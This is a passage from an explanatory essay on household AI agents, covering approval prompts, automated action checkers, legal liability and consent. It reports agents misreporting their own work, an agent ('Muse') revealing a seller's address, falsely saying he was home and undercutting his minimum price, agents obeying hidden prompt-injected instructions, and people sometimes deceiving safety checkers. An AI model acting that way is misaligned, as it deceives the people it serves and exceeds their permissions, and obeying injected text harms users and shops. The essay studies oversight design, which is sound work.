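| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
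| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, a reviewer shown the combined consequence would learn that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoice data. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence led to an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than a plain log, but this advantage was uncertain, as the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. The volunteers were unpaid and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, so the results are promising but not firm proof.

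Similar problems can arise in household errands without any hidden instructions. An agent might book a non-refundable hotel and then ask its principal to approve the flight. Refusing the flight would mean losing the money spent on the hotel, so the agent has already largely chosen the destination. Or it might reject forty flats and ask for permission to arrange a viewing of the forty-first. The principal can refuse that flat but never learns about the rejected ones, including one beside a busy market that they might have liked.

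A prompt can also arrive in time but reach someone who cannot see the scene, like the remote assistant in the Waymo school bus incident. A homeowner abroad who reads "The gas engineer is here. Unlock the door?" is in a similar position. If the agent is wrong about who the visitor is, the homeowner cannot tell from the message alone. A picture from the door camera would help, as would the gas company's record of the appointment.

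Many current prompts contain even less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites products that show only "Allow this action?" *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt had not explained the effect on the files (a few reports involved both).

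### Alternatives to asking every time

Designers can have an agent ask for approval less often, give the person time to cancel, or report afterwards, or they can have another program check its actions. These methods differ most when the person does not respond, as Matt Robb's keyboard sale illustrates.

| Method | In the keyboard sale | If Robb does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only for irreversible acts | Muse asks before giving out the address, but not before each message | The address stays private |
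| A delay with a cancel button | Muse announces that it will send the address in ten minutes | The buyer gets the address |
| A report afterwards, with undo | Muse tells Robb that the buyer has the address | The buyer keeps it, as he would even if Robb objected |
| A second checker | Another program compares the message with Robb's limits | The checker decides |

An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions could ask very rarely. In a February 2026 study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers appeared irreversible. If that held for errands, an agent would ask before one action in 125. But nearly half of the actions in the study involved software engineering, and a language model made the estimates. Selling belongings and letting people into the house would probably involve more irreversible actions.

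There is good evidence that designers can reduce the number of approval prompts, but much less that people then read the remaining ones more carefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that Anthropic cut the prompts in Claude Code by 84% by letting it work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can do little harm. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points took 13.54% less time than confirming it at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. This time saving is weak evidence of whether people would catch a dangerous act.

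In one result from Yan, however, participants who received fewer prompts approved a larger share of unrequested actions. A second group of 35 participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then received about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the group asked to approve every action, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The two groups felt about equally in control.

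The reason is unclear, but setting rules may have made people feel protected and therefore less careful. The comparison is also uneven, because "never" rules had already removed some actions from the second group's prompts. Still, the result suggests that fewer questions don't necessarily get better answers. No task that day required private data, so "never" would have been the better rule for it, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

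**A delay with a cancel button** means that the agent announces an action, waits, and goes ahead unless the person cancels, whereas an agent that asks for approval does not act without an answer. The delay suits acts where waiting causes problems and mistakes are easy to correct, such as reordering detergent before it runs out. It does not suit the address case, because someone who is asleep or on a plane would be no better protected than if the agent had acted at once. The length of the delay should therefore depend on when the person is likely to see the message. Yan suggests short countdowns for reversible actions but did not test them, and no published study appears to measure how often people would cancel an agent's mistake in time.

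**Reports afterwards** let the principal see how the errand turned out at a convenient time. But an agent may misreport its own work. In 10.3% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. They recommend giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or a short video replay, but they did not test this.

People can misjudge an agent's work even when the record of it is accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work from a record of its actions. According to Hossain and colleagues, the paper's new display helped people find errors faster but also increased false confidence. People can also overlook a poor result because they have nothing to compare it with. In Project Deal, people whose agents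 got worse prices did not rate their deals as less fair.

This problem could get worse over time. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that people who keep delegating an activity may lose the skill they need to supervise it. Someone who has not bought groceries for three years may no longer know what a fair price is. The argument is plausible, but Mateescu offers no measurements to support it.

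An undo button adds protection only when the action can be reversed. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This could help people decide which requests deserve attention, though its effect on their decisions is unknown.

The evidence is strongest for **a second checker**, a separate program, usually another language model, that examines a proposed action before it happens. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, and it did not get worse in long sessions. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so a human reviewer behind the checker would have added very little.

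OpenAI reports similar results for Codex, its programming agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Without the checker, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The checker approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, so the user had to answer three questions instead of 720. In a separate test with artificial examples of agents going too far, the checker blocked 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people trying to deceive the checker sometimes succeeded, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

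Both sets of figures come from companies testing their own products on programming tasks. There is less evidence on everyday errands. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model reviewed each action and sent doubtful ones to the participant for approval. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, along with three necessary ones. The participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so flagging them achieved little in those cases.

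Checkers of this kind are moving beyond programming. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic said that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on several subscription plans. Muse already has a checker, the Sentinel, but the keyboard buyer still received Robb's address. Robb's "always allow" setting covered the message, so a checker that examined only his permissions would have allowed it.

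## Who is responsible when the agent gets it wrong?

No setting, prompt or checker prevented Muse's mistakes in Matt Robb's two sales. The keyboard buyer made a wasted trip, a stranger learned Robb's address, and Muse apparently indicated that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum for another item. Contract law determines whether a deal that software makes binds its user. If an agent's mistake injures someone or damages property, negligence and product liability law determine who pays. Whether anyone is morally to blame is a separate question.

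### Actual and apparent authority

Agency law has long dealt with representatives who go beyond their instructions. A human agent has **actual authority** to do what the principal has asked and anything else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. **Apparent authority** depends on what the principal has led other people to believe the agent may do.

Suppose Robb had asked a friend, Nadia, to sell the keyboard for at least $12, and had written in the listing that buyers should deal with her. Nadia forgets the limit and accepts $8. She had no actual authority to do that, but the listing gave the buyer good reason to think she could set the price. The buyer can hold Robb to the deal, and Robb can claim the missing $4 from Nadia. If the buyer had known about the minimum, Robb could have refused to sell, or he could have ratified the deal by handing over the keyboard for $8 anyway.

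Apparent authority puts the loss on Robb because he chose Nadia and could have published his minimum, while the buyer could do neither. The rule is old and widespread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the Indian Contract Act of 1872 bound principals whose conduct had led someone to believe the agent was authorised.

### Why software cannot take the friend's place

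*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that a language model does not meet the legal definition of an agent, because it has no legal personality and cannot consent to act for anyone. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* says the same is true in Europe. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarizes American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

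Robb can sue Nadia if she breaches her duties of loyalty and care to him, but Muse has no such duties and owns nothing it could pay damages with. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the law has to place a human agent's duties on someone else, such as whoever deploys the software. In a household, it is not obvious who that is. Meta built and runs Muse, but Robb connected it to his account and chose its permissions.

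The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which is law in 49 American states according to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), validates contracts made by software. It calls such software "electronic agents", but it means tools rather than legal agents. The act also lets people undo some of their own mistakes, but that rule does not cover mistakes made by their software agents. For example, a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on an automated website can cancel if the site gave no chance to correct the error and the shopper reports it promptly.

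Businesses have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him the difference. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, also says a business is responsible for its own agent.

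These examples concern software that a company uses with its customers. The company can test, change or switch off its chatbot. Someone who sends an agent to buy a lamp has much less control over the software and knows less about it, but may still be responsible for the purchase.

### Attribution under the UN's model law

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law between countries, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting. A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The official guide to the law describes automated systems as tools without a will of their own (UNCITRAL, 2025).

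Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute what a system does. If they have not agreed, the system's action "is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". Attribution "shall not be denied on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

More than one person may seem to be the user. Under the guide, courts should look for whoever has the strongest link to the action, considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the keyboard sale, Meta had more control over how Muse worked. But Robb switched it on to sell his keyboard, set its permissions, and would have received the money. He did not need to know about each message. A court applying Article 7 would therefore probably attribute Muse's acceptance to Robb.

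UNCITRAL's model law separates attribution, which identifies the person behind an action, from liability, which other law decides. Attributing an agent's action to someone therefore would not settle who pays. The model law also leaves open any claim the user has against the company supplying the system.

Article 8 offers the user a way out. It is optional, because during the drafting some thought that ordinary contract law could deal with surprises and that a special rule might interfere with it. A country that adopts the article stops the other party from relying on the software's action if two conditions are both met:

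- The user "could not reasonably have expected the action".
- The other party "knew or could reasonably be expected to have known" that the user did not expect it.

The first condition depends on what a reasonable person in the user's position could have expected, whatever this user actually thought. The second can be met by showing what the other party knew or ought to have known. According to the guide, the article covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but produce a strange result. The examples in this table are invented.

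| What the agent does | Could the user have expected it? | Did the shop know, or should it have known? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a snowboard the user already owns | Probably | No | The user must pay |
| Orders 400 cartons of milk for a home that usually buys two | Probably not | Yes, from earlier orders | The shop cannot insist |
| Obeys hidden instructions that the shop put on its page | Probably not | Yes | The shop cannot insist |
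| Obeys hidden instructions that a hacker put there | Probably not | No | The user must pay |

In the hacker example, neither the shop nor the user did anything wrong, but the user still loses. The user also loses under apparent authority, again because the user chose the agent and the shop had no warning.

Two features of household agents make Article 8 less useful than it looks. First, makers such as Meta warn their customers about mistakes, and a shop could argue that anyone who has read the warning should expect almost any mistake. The guide says that information about a system may be relevant but need not be decisive, because the user may not understand it. Courts would be sensible to ask whether the user could have expected this kind of error on this scale, since a general warning about mistakes would not lead anyone to expect 400 cartons of milk.

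The other problem is that the shop often cannot see the user's limits, such as the maximum price in an AP2 mandate. Hiding the maximum protects the user during bargaining, but if the agent overspends and no payment company enforces the limit, a shop that never saw it has no reason to think anything is wrong. The second condition then fails, which weakens the user's case in a dispute.

### Whose intention counts?

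Contract law often depends on what a person knew or intended, but nobody may have known about an automated deal when it happened. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining the user's state of mind from how the system was programmed and the circumstances in which it was put to use, but decided to leave the question to judges.

The Singapore Court of Appeal considered this question in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program. They found he had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and held that the exchange had no right to cancel.

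This reasoning is hard to apply to household errands because the user of a shopping agent has usually not written any code. The company's programmers wrote the software without knowing that this user wanted a keyboard. The user's instructions are a better guide to what the user intended, and a signed mandate is better evidence of those instructions than anyone's memory. But the mandate would help the user only against a shop that had reason to know what it contained.

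*Moffatt* concerned wrong advice, and *Quoine* concerned professional traders. No reported decision appears to settle who pays when a consumer's own AI agent buys the wrong thing.

### The European Law Institute's exception for consumers

The European Law Institute, an independent association that proposes improvements to European law, has changed its approach to consumers. The third principle in its *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) attributes an automated decision to the operator that uses the system. In 2025 the institute adopted model rules for software that makes contracts for consumers (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). These rules are proposals and have no legal force of their own.

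The model rules cover a consumer's contract with the company that supplies the assistant, and the contract the consumer makes with a business, such as a shop, using the assistant. Under Article 6, the supplier must keep the consumer in control, for example by having the assistant wait for confirmation or give the consumer a chance to object.

When the assistant's behaviour "deviate[s] from reasonable expectations", Article 22 limits how far its actions are attributed to the consumer, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). The institute describes this limit as a critical safeguard against malfunction and overreach.

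As summarized here, Article 22 favors the consumer more than UNCITRAL's Article 8, which also requires that the shop knew or had reason to know of the problem. If a hacker hides instructions on a shop's page and the agent obeys them, UNCITRAL's rule leaves the consumer with the purchase. Article 22 could free the consumer and leave the shop with a cancelled sale, if obeying a hacker counts as a departure from reasonable expectations.

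Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, raised the question of fairness to traders at the institute's webinar in June 2025. She also thought that some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the added legal certainty but warned that parts of the rules might go too far.

Tang's first concern is serious, because a small shop that delivers exactly what an agent ordered is as innocent as the consumer. The best answer is that the shop could claim its loss from the supplier, which wrote the assistant's software and can reduce its errors, while the consumer and the shop can only react to them. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* also covers suppliers' liability to third parties. How fair the exception is depends largely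 on whether a shop could recover its loss from the supplier without spending more than the sale was worth.

Existing European law leaves this question mostly open. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) gives three examples: an agent that buys the wrong product, one that malfunctions and exceeds a spending limit, and one that sends money after a prompt injection. Busch finds little specific guidance on how the consumer, the agent's provider and the trader should share such losses. He helped to write the institute's rules, so he had reason to look for gaps that they would fill. But BEUC, the European consumer organisation, sees the same problem. Its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asks lawmakers to clarify the rules for contracts that AI systems manage.

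### Shops' terms, returns and refunds

Shops can set their own rule in their terms of sale without waiting for lawmakers. The American chain Target did so in March 2026. Its terms treat purchases by a customer's AI agent as authorised by the customer, who can still return the goods.

For many mistakes, the right to return goods matters more than the rule on attribution. A customer whose agent bought a green lamp instead of a blue one can take it back without proving what the agent was told. Similarly, European law usually lets consumers withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, regardless of whether they or their agents chose badly. But this right does not cover hotel rooms for fixed dates, concert tickets or food that spoils, so the agent's authority can still be disputed for those purchases.

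A customer might also ask the card company to reverse the payment. American federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It counts a use as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Someone who gave an agent a card for shopping will find it hard to call a poor purchase unauthorised, and terms like Target's make it harder. The customer has a better argument if the agent broke a clear limit. Busch considers it unresolved whether Europe's rules on unauthorised payments adequately protect people when agents pay.

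A more balanced contract is possible. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer companies a choice of clauses for sharing the risk. The European Law Institute has not yet approved their May 2026 draft. They say that no common definition of an "unexpected outcome" exists, and propose three.

Suppose a seller sets a private minimum of $200 and the agent accepts $100. The table applies each definition to this invented sale.

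| An outcome is unexpected if it | Does the $100 sale qualify? |
|---|---|
| falls outside the limits in the contract between the two sides | Only if that contract contained the minimum |
| was not reasonable for the parties to expect | Arguable, since used goods often sell for half the asking price |
| deviates from the settings the user chose in line with that contract | Yes, if the contract lets sellers set their own minimum |

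The third definition is best for the seller and worst for the buyer, who can't see the settings. One proposed clause reduces the unfairness by requiring the seller to object promptly or accept the sale. Without a deadline, the seller could wait for a better offer and only then decide whether the agent had made a mistake.

An online marketplace could put such a clause in its terms, so that it applied between all its buyers and sellers. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote their draft for businesses, and they warn that a consumer version would need changes and would have to comply with the rules against unfair terms. For example, a deadline of a few hours might suit a company that monitors its software all day but be too short for a seller who is on a plane.

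### Injuries and damaged property

The rules on attribution determine who is party to a deal, but many of the people an agent harms have not made one. For example, an agent might turn off the heating in January to save money while a family is away. The pipes then freeze and burst, and water comes through the ceiling of a downstairs neighbour who never dealt with the agent or its owner.

In most legal systems the neighbour could sue for **negligence**, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The family may have been careless if it gave the agent control of the heating without setting a minimum temperature. The agent's maker may have been careless if it knew from earlier complaints that the software did this. The thermostat's maker could have built in a lower limit that no command can override. Several of them may share the liability, and the neighbour must show what each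 did wrong.

When the agent is human, agency law offers another way to assign responsibility. Employers are liable for harm their employees do at work, even if the employers were careful, largely because they control how the work is done. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt points out that if liability for an AI agent also depends on control, its operator could avoid liability by failing to control it.

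If liability rises with how much a user supervises the agent, users have an incentive not to supervise it. Negligence law weakens this incentive, because leaving an agent in charge of the boiler without any supervision or limits could itself be careless. The incentive remains where harm is hard to foresee, since a user who never checks the agent's activity will also never see a warning sign. Basing liability on the supervision a reasonable person would have provided, rather than on how much the user did provide, would remove the incentive.

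*Law at the Speed of AI* also describes "orphan" agents with no identifiable person behind them, perhaps because the person who set one up has died. It proposes that no agent should be able to do important business unless a register links it to a responsible person or company. The register would help a buyer who has paid an agent and cannot find the seller, but it would not settle how the neighbour should divide the bill between the family and the software company. British law on driverless cars goes further by giving a specified company duties for how the car drives.

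Under **product liability**, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes even if the company took every reasonable precaution, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The European Union's original 1985 directive left it unclear whether software on its own counted as a product. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court can take into account that it keeps learning after its release.

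The revised directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. When the technology is so complicated that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its link to the damage if the injured person shows that it is likely. These rules would help the neighbour, who has no access to the agent's records.

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. An agent that Europeans were already using in the autumn may therefore stay under the old rules, although an update that substantially changes the software could bring it under the new ones.

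The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data files, but not purely financial loss or breaches of privacy. An agent's maker may therefore have to pay if the agent floods the flat downstairs, but the victim needs a different claim if the agent books the wrong flight or gives out an address. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some claims based on fault easier to prove. It announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* records, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

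### Who deserves the blame?

Courts can order someone to pay without deciding that they did anything wrong. In a 2004 article, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines there may be nobody to blame, which he called a **responsibility gap**. People are morally responsible for what they could foresee and control. A machine that changes its behaviour through experience can do things that neither its maker nor its user could predict or prevent, so it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

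The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite result, in which a person with little real control over an automated system is blamed for its failure. She called such a person a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and she argued that the person similarly absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators dealt with confusing automated systems and then received much of the blame.

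Both descriptions fit part of Robb's experience. He did not predict that Muse would tell a buyer he was at home, and probably no engineer at Meta did either. But the discussion soon centred on the "always allow" option. Robb chose it, so he is partly responsible. If that one misunderstood choice means he is blamed for everything that followed, his position is close to what Elish describes.

Matthias's argument is weaker when applied to kinds of mistakes rather than individual ones. A company that lets software arrange meetings can foresee that it will sometimes send people to a door that nobody opens, even if nobody could have foreseen the words "Yep, I'm here!" at 9:27 that evening. We expect dog owners to use a lead even though they don't know whom their dogs will bite. People knowingly decide to release or use an unpredictable system, and we can judge whether they took suitable precautions.

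Another view is that whoever gains from delegating should bear the foreseeable losses. Employers' liability for their employees rests partly on this idea, and UNCITRAL lists benefit among the factors for deciding who used a system. The principle has the advantage of not requiring anyone to be at fault. It protects the buyer in particular, since he gained nothing from Robb's use of Muse.

Dividing the cost by who benefits is less helpful between the user and the maker, because both gain. Robb was spared some haggling over a keyboard worth 15 Canadian dollars. Meta gains subscribers and experience it can use to improve its product. People who depend most on agents, such as those who can't leave the house, also gain the most from them and may be the least able to pay. A strict division by benefit would charge them more than people who use agents for fun.

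Responsibility should also depend on who could reasonably have prevented the error. The user should pay for errors caused by unclear wishes or by settings that a careful person would have understood. The maker should pay for errors caused by settings that many people misread or by software that breaks a clear limit. Insurance should cover errors that neither could have prevented, and the maker can spread their cost over all its customers. Some harm will still be nobody's fault, as Matthias argued, but the injured person will be compensated.

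### The three losses

Robb lives in Toronto, so Ontario law would govern any real claim over the keyboard, but the principles above still show who would tend to bear each loss.

| Loss | Who suffers it | Who might have to make it good | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wasted trip | The buyer | Robb | The sum is tiny |
| The disclosed address | Robb | Meta | Robb chose "always allow" |
| The low offer | Robb, if it became a sale | Meta | It may have been only a hint |

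Muse accepted the buyer's offer from Robb's account, and the buyer had no sign that Robb didn't know about it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, or under UNCITRAL's Article 7, the acceptance would count as Robb's. Robb could not rely on Article 8, because the buyer had no reason to suspect a mistake. Robb probably had a contract to sell the keyboard and failed to hand it over. The buyer could ask for the bus fare for his trip and perhaps the extra cost of a similar keyboard, but courts rarely compensate people for a spoiled evening.

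The acceptance and the address brought the buyer to the building. He was already outside when Muse sent the false message that Robb was there, so that message, though the most striking part of the story, caused the least of this loss.

The "Sent By Muse" label that Robb proposed could also have changed the legal position. A buyer who sees it knows that Robb may not have read the message, and so has more reason to check if the message looks odd. It would be fair to expect a buyer to check an absurdly low price, but unfair to let sellers use the label to back out of every ordinary deal. The label should therefore count only as a warning about unusual messages.

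Morally, Robb owed the buyer an apology even if he was hardly to blame, because the buyer had come to see him. Meta is at least as responsible, because it designed a permission that a professional technology reviewer misunderstood.

The law would treat Robb as the sender of the message that revealed the address, and he also suffered the loss, so attribution does not help him. He would have to claim against Meta, either for supplying a service that did not do what Meta had led him to expect or under privacy law. Meta's review found no breach of the applicable privacy rules, but it was not independent. Meta's best defence is that Robb typed the address into a template and allowed Muse to send messages. Robb's best reply is that he did not thereby permit Muse to reveal the address before he had agreed to a sale.

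The loss is also hard to value. As far as anyone knows, the buyer used the address only to come for a keyboard. The EU's revised directive would not help someone in Robb's position because it does not cover breaches of privacy. If a burglar had used the address, Robb could put a value on the stolen property, but would have to show that Meta was responsible for making another person's crime possible.

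If Muse only hinted that Robb might accept $100 less, there was no sale. Robb could refuse, but he would be in a weaker bargaining position. If Muse made a firm offer and the buyer accepted it, Robb would probably have to sell, because buyers cannot see a seller's private minimum and a $100 discount on used goods may look normal.

The European Law Institute's exception would not free him, even if it were law. The Institute's rules concern contracts between a consumer and a business, and Robb was dealing with other private individuals on Marketplace. For the same reason, he could not count on a shop's return policy or a consumer's right to withdraw from an online purchase. Private sales are among the first errands companies have offered to take over, and they give the user fewer ways out of a bad deal than buying from a business does.

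Robb's claim against Meta would be stronger here than for the address, because Meta has acknowledged the mistake and cannot blame a setting he overlooked. Few people would go to court over $100, but this kind of error is easy to prove from the agent's records, which contain both the minimum and the message. A maker could promise to refund the difference automatically whenever its agent closes a deal beyond a numerical limit the user set.

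## Who has to consent, and can an agent consent for someone?

Consent often determines whether an agent may act at all, so it matters before liability rules, which determine who pays after an agent has harmed someone. Matt Robb could let Muse sell his keyboard, but he could not agree on the buyer's behalf that the buyer would spend an evening outside the building.

### Authority and consent

A principal gives an agent authority to act for them. Consent is a person's permission for someone to do something to them or their property that would otherwise be wrong. According to *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers and the public almost universally accept that valid consent makes such an act permissible.

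An errand may need both the user's authorisation and someone else's consent. Suppose a man asks his agent to have a dead branch cut from his tree, and the tree surgeon can reach it only from the garden next door. The man can authorise the booking and the payment, but only the neighbour can consent to the tree surgeon working from her garden.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent, because the entitlement is still theirs. On this argument, the agent must also keep to its user's limits, so someone who is not allowed to read a flatmate's email is not allowed to have an agent read it either.

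Companies disagree about how far a user's authority goes. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that its Comet agent had improperly accessed customers' accounts and disguised automated browsing as human activity. Perplexity disputes the claims. One question is whether Comet, which acts for people who choose to use it, also needs Amazon's permission. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists reasons a platform might refuse, including fraud detection, congestion and other users' privacy.

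### What makes consent valid

*Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) takes the usual conditions of valid consent from medical ethics. The person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose freely. European data protection law also requires consent to be specific, with separate agreement to each purpose, and lets people withdraw it at any time.

Suppose an agent books a restaurant table for a diner and accepts terms she never sees, including a €30 no-show charge and permission to pass her allergies to a marketing company. *Anumati* (2026) points out that under section 14 of the American Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a contract made by an electronic agent binds the person using it even if they are unaware of the contract. The diner may therefore have a binding contract, but it is less clear whether she has consented to everything in it.

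She is a competent adult and could have eaten elsewhere, so she had the capacity to consent and was free to refuse. But her consent was not informed, because she knew only that there would be some terms. If she had told the agent to accept cancellation charges of up to €50, her consent was specific enough to cover the €30 charge. It did not cover the use of her allergy information for marketing, which is unrelated to the dinner. She can in theory withdraw that permission, but she has no reason to try while she doesn't know it exists.

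Hardly anyone reads terms, so an agent that reads all of them and mentions the €30 charge could leave the diner better informed than if she had clicked "I agree" herself. But the agent must tell her about the charge before accepting it, and it should refuse or refer to her any request for personal data that the booking doesn't need.

### Consent through a proxy

Philosophers have mostly discussed proxy consent for patients who can no longer decide. Wrigley, in *Consent for others*, calls the standard justification the "extension view". On this view, people's right to make decisions about their own lives covers their future, so they can leave written instructions or appoint a proxy, whose decisions then have the same moral authority as their own. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason for respecting earlier decisions: people should be able to shape their whole lives by the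 values they hold most important.

One objection based on personal identity is that if a person continues to exist only while their memories and consciousness do, someone with severe dementia may no longer be the person who gave the instructions. The instructions would then have no authority over the current patient's treatment, because they came from someone else. This objection does not apply to a traveller on a plane, who will still be the same person after landing.

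Wrigley's own objection is that appointing a proxy gives people less control over their future than they may expect. If a proxy's decision has less authority than the patient's own, doctors need not respect it as they would the patient's. If it has the same authority, the proxy could appoint another proxy, leaving the patient with a decision-maker they never chose.

The dilemma is easier to escape for errands. Wrigley notes that competent people often let others act for them with limited authority, and a principal can forbid an agent from passing that authority on. He also suggests that we might respect a proxy's decision because the proxy is trustworthy. A friend who agrees to something for an absent person can explain the decision and take the blame, but an AI agent has no comparable standing.

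The most defensible role for an agent is therefore to communicate consent that its principal has already given. If a woman has agreed to a plumber's visit on any weekday morning, her agent may choose Tuesday at ten and tell the plumber, because her consent covers that time. If she has said nothing about visits, she has not consented, even if the agent correctly predicts that she would agree.

### Does "always allow" cover an act nobody foresaw?

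*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three philosophical views of what consent is. These views lead to different conclusions about the "always allow" permission in the keyboard sale.

- If consent is **a state of mind**, Robb never consented to Muse giving out his address without asking, because he expected it to ask.
- If consent is **an act of communication**, choosing "always allow" counts, and the question is what that choice told Meta.
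- If consent **requires both**, Robb consented only to what he had in mind and also communicated.

Apeiron and colleagues adopt the view that requires both. They add that consent applies to a particular agent, action and goal, so changing any of these requires new consent. Consent also lasts until someone acts to change it, so a parent who lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep is still consenting.

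On this account, Robb's setting went wrong because it did not separate accepting an offer, revealing an address and claiming that the seller is at home. The word "always" was not the problem, since a seller can permit an agent to answer "Is this still available?" for months without renewing the permission.

Wrigley describes an argument that a decision made in advance may not be valid, because a valid decision must be adequately informed and nobody can be informed about every situation that may arise. He says the argument does not affect a specific instruction about something the person understood well, if the information is still correct. For everything else, he recommends regular updates.

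An "always allow" permission can therefore count as consent to a later act that nobody foresaw in detail, as long as the act is of the kind the person agreed to. Robb typed his address into a template, so he could expect some buyer to receive it eventually. But he had not agreed to anything like a false claim that he was at the door.

Other people, such as the buyer, may still be entitled to rely on such a permission. Meta has a weaker case for relying on it, because Meta wrote the setting and could have listed what it covered.

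OpenAI used the same design in a plugin, released in August 2026, that lets ChatGPT read and send a user's Apple Messages. Centrum.cz's *Jen na vlastní riziko* (2026) reports that the user normally confirms each message, except in chats set to "always allowed to send". Limiting the permission to one chat controls who receives the messages but not what they contain.

### Four levels of delegation

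In an article for Tech Policy Press, trainee lawyer Camillia Rida suggests that safeguards should become stricter as an agent does more by itself. She describes four levels under European law.

| Level | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting | The agent fills a cart and the user decides | An explicit yes from the user, and notice that people are dealing with an AI |
| Low-risk automation | The agent renews a subscription | Limits set by the user, and clear information without manipulative design |
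| Acting on the user's behalf | The agent books, buys or sometimes signs | Authority that the other side can verify, and strong customer authentication for payments |
| Coordinating several services | The agent compares, books, pays and forwards the invoice | Precise contract rules, approved services, budgets, a kill switch, clear notices and, where required, electronic signatures |

According to Rida, the digital identity wallet that the European Union is introducing could hold an official statement that a certain agent may spend up to €100 for a certain person, and a shop could check the statement online. When an agent acts on the user's behalf, she says, the user is bound only within the authority given, except in cases of apparent authority. Mistake, fraud and duress can still invalidate the user's consent, for instance when a deceptive screen led to it.

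Muse was acting for Robb when it accepted an offer, but the buyer had no statement of Robb's permission to check. A verifiable permission would have helped both Robb and the buyer.

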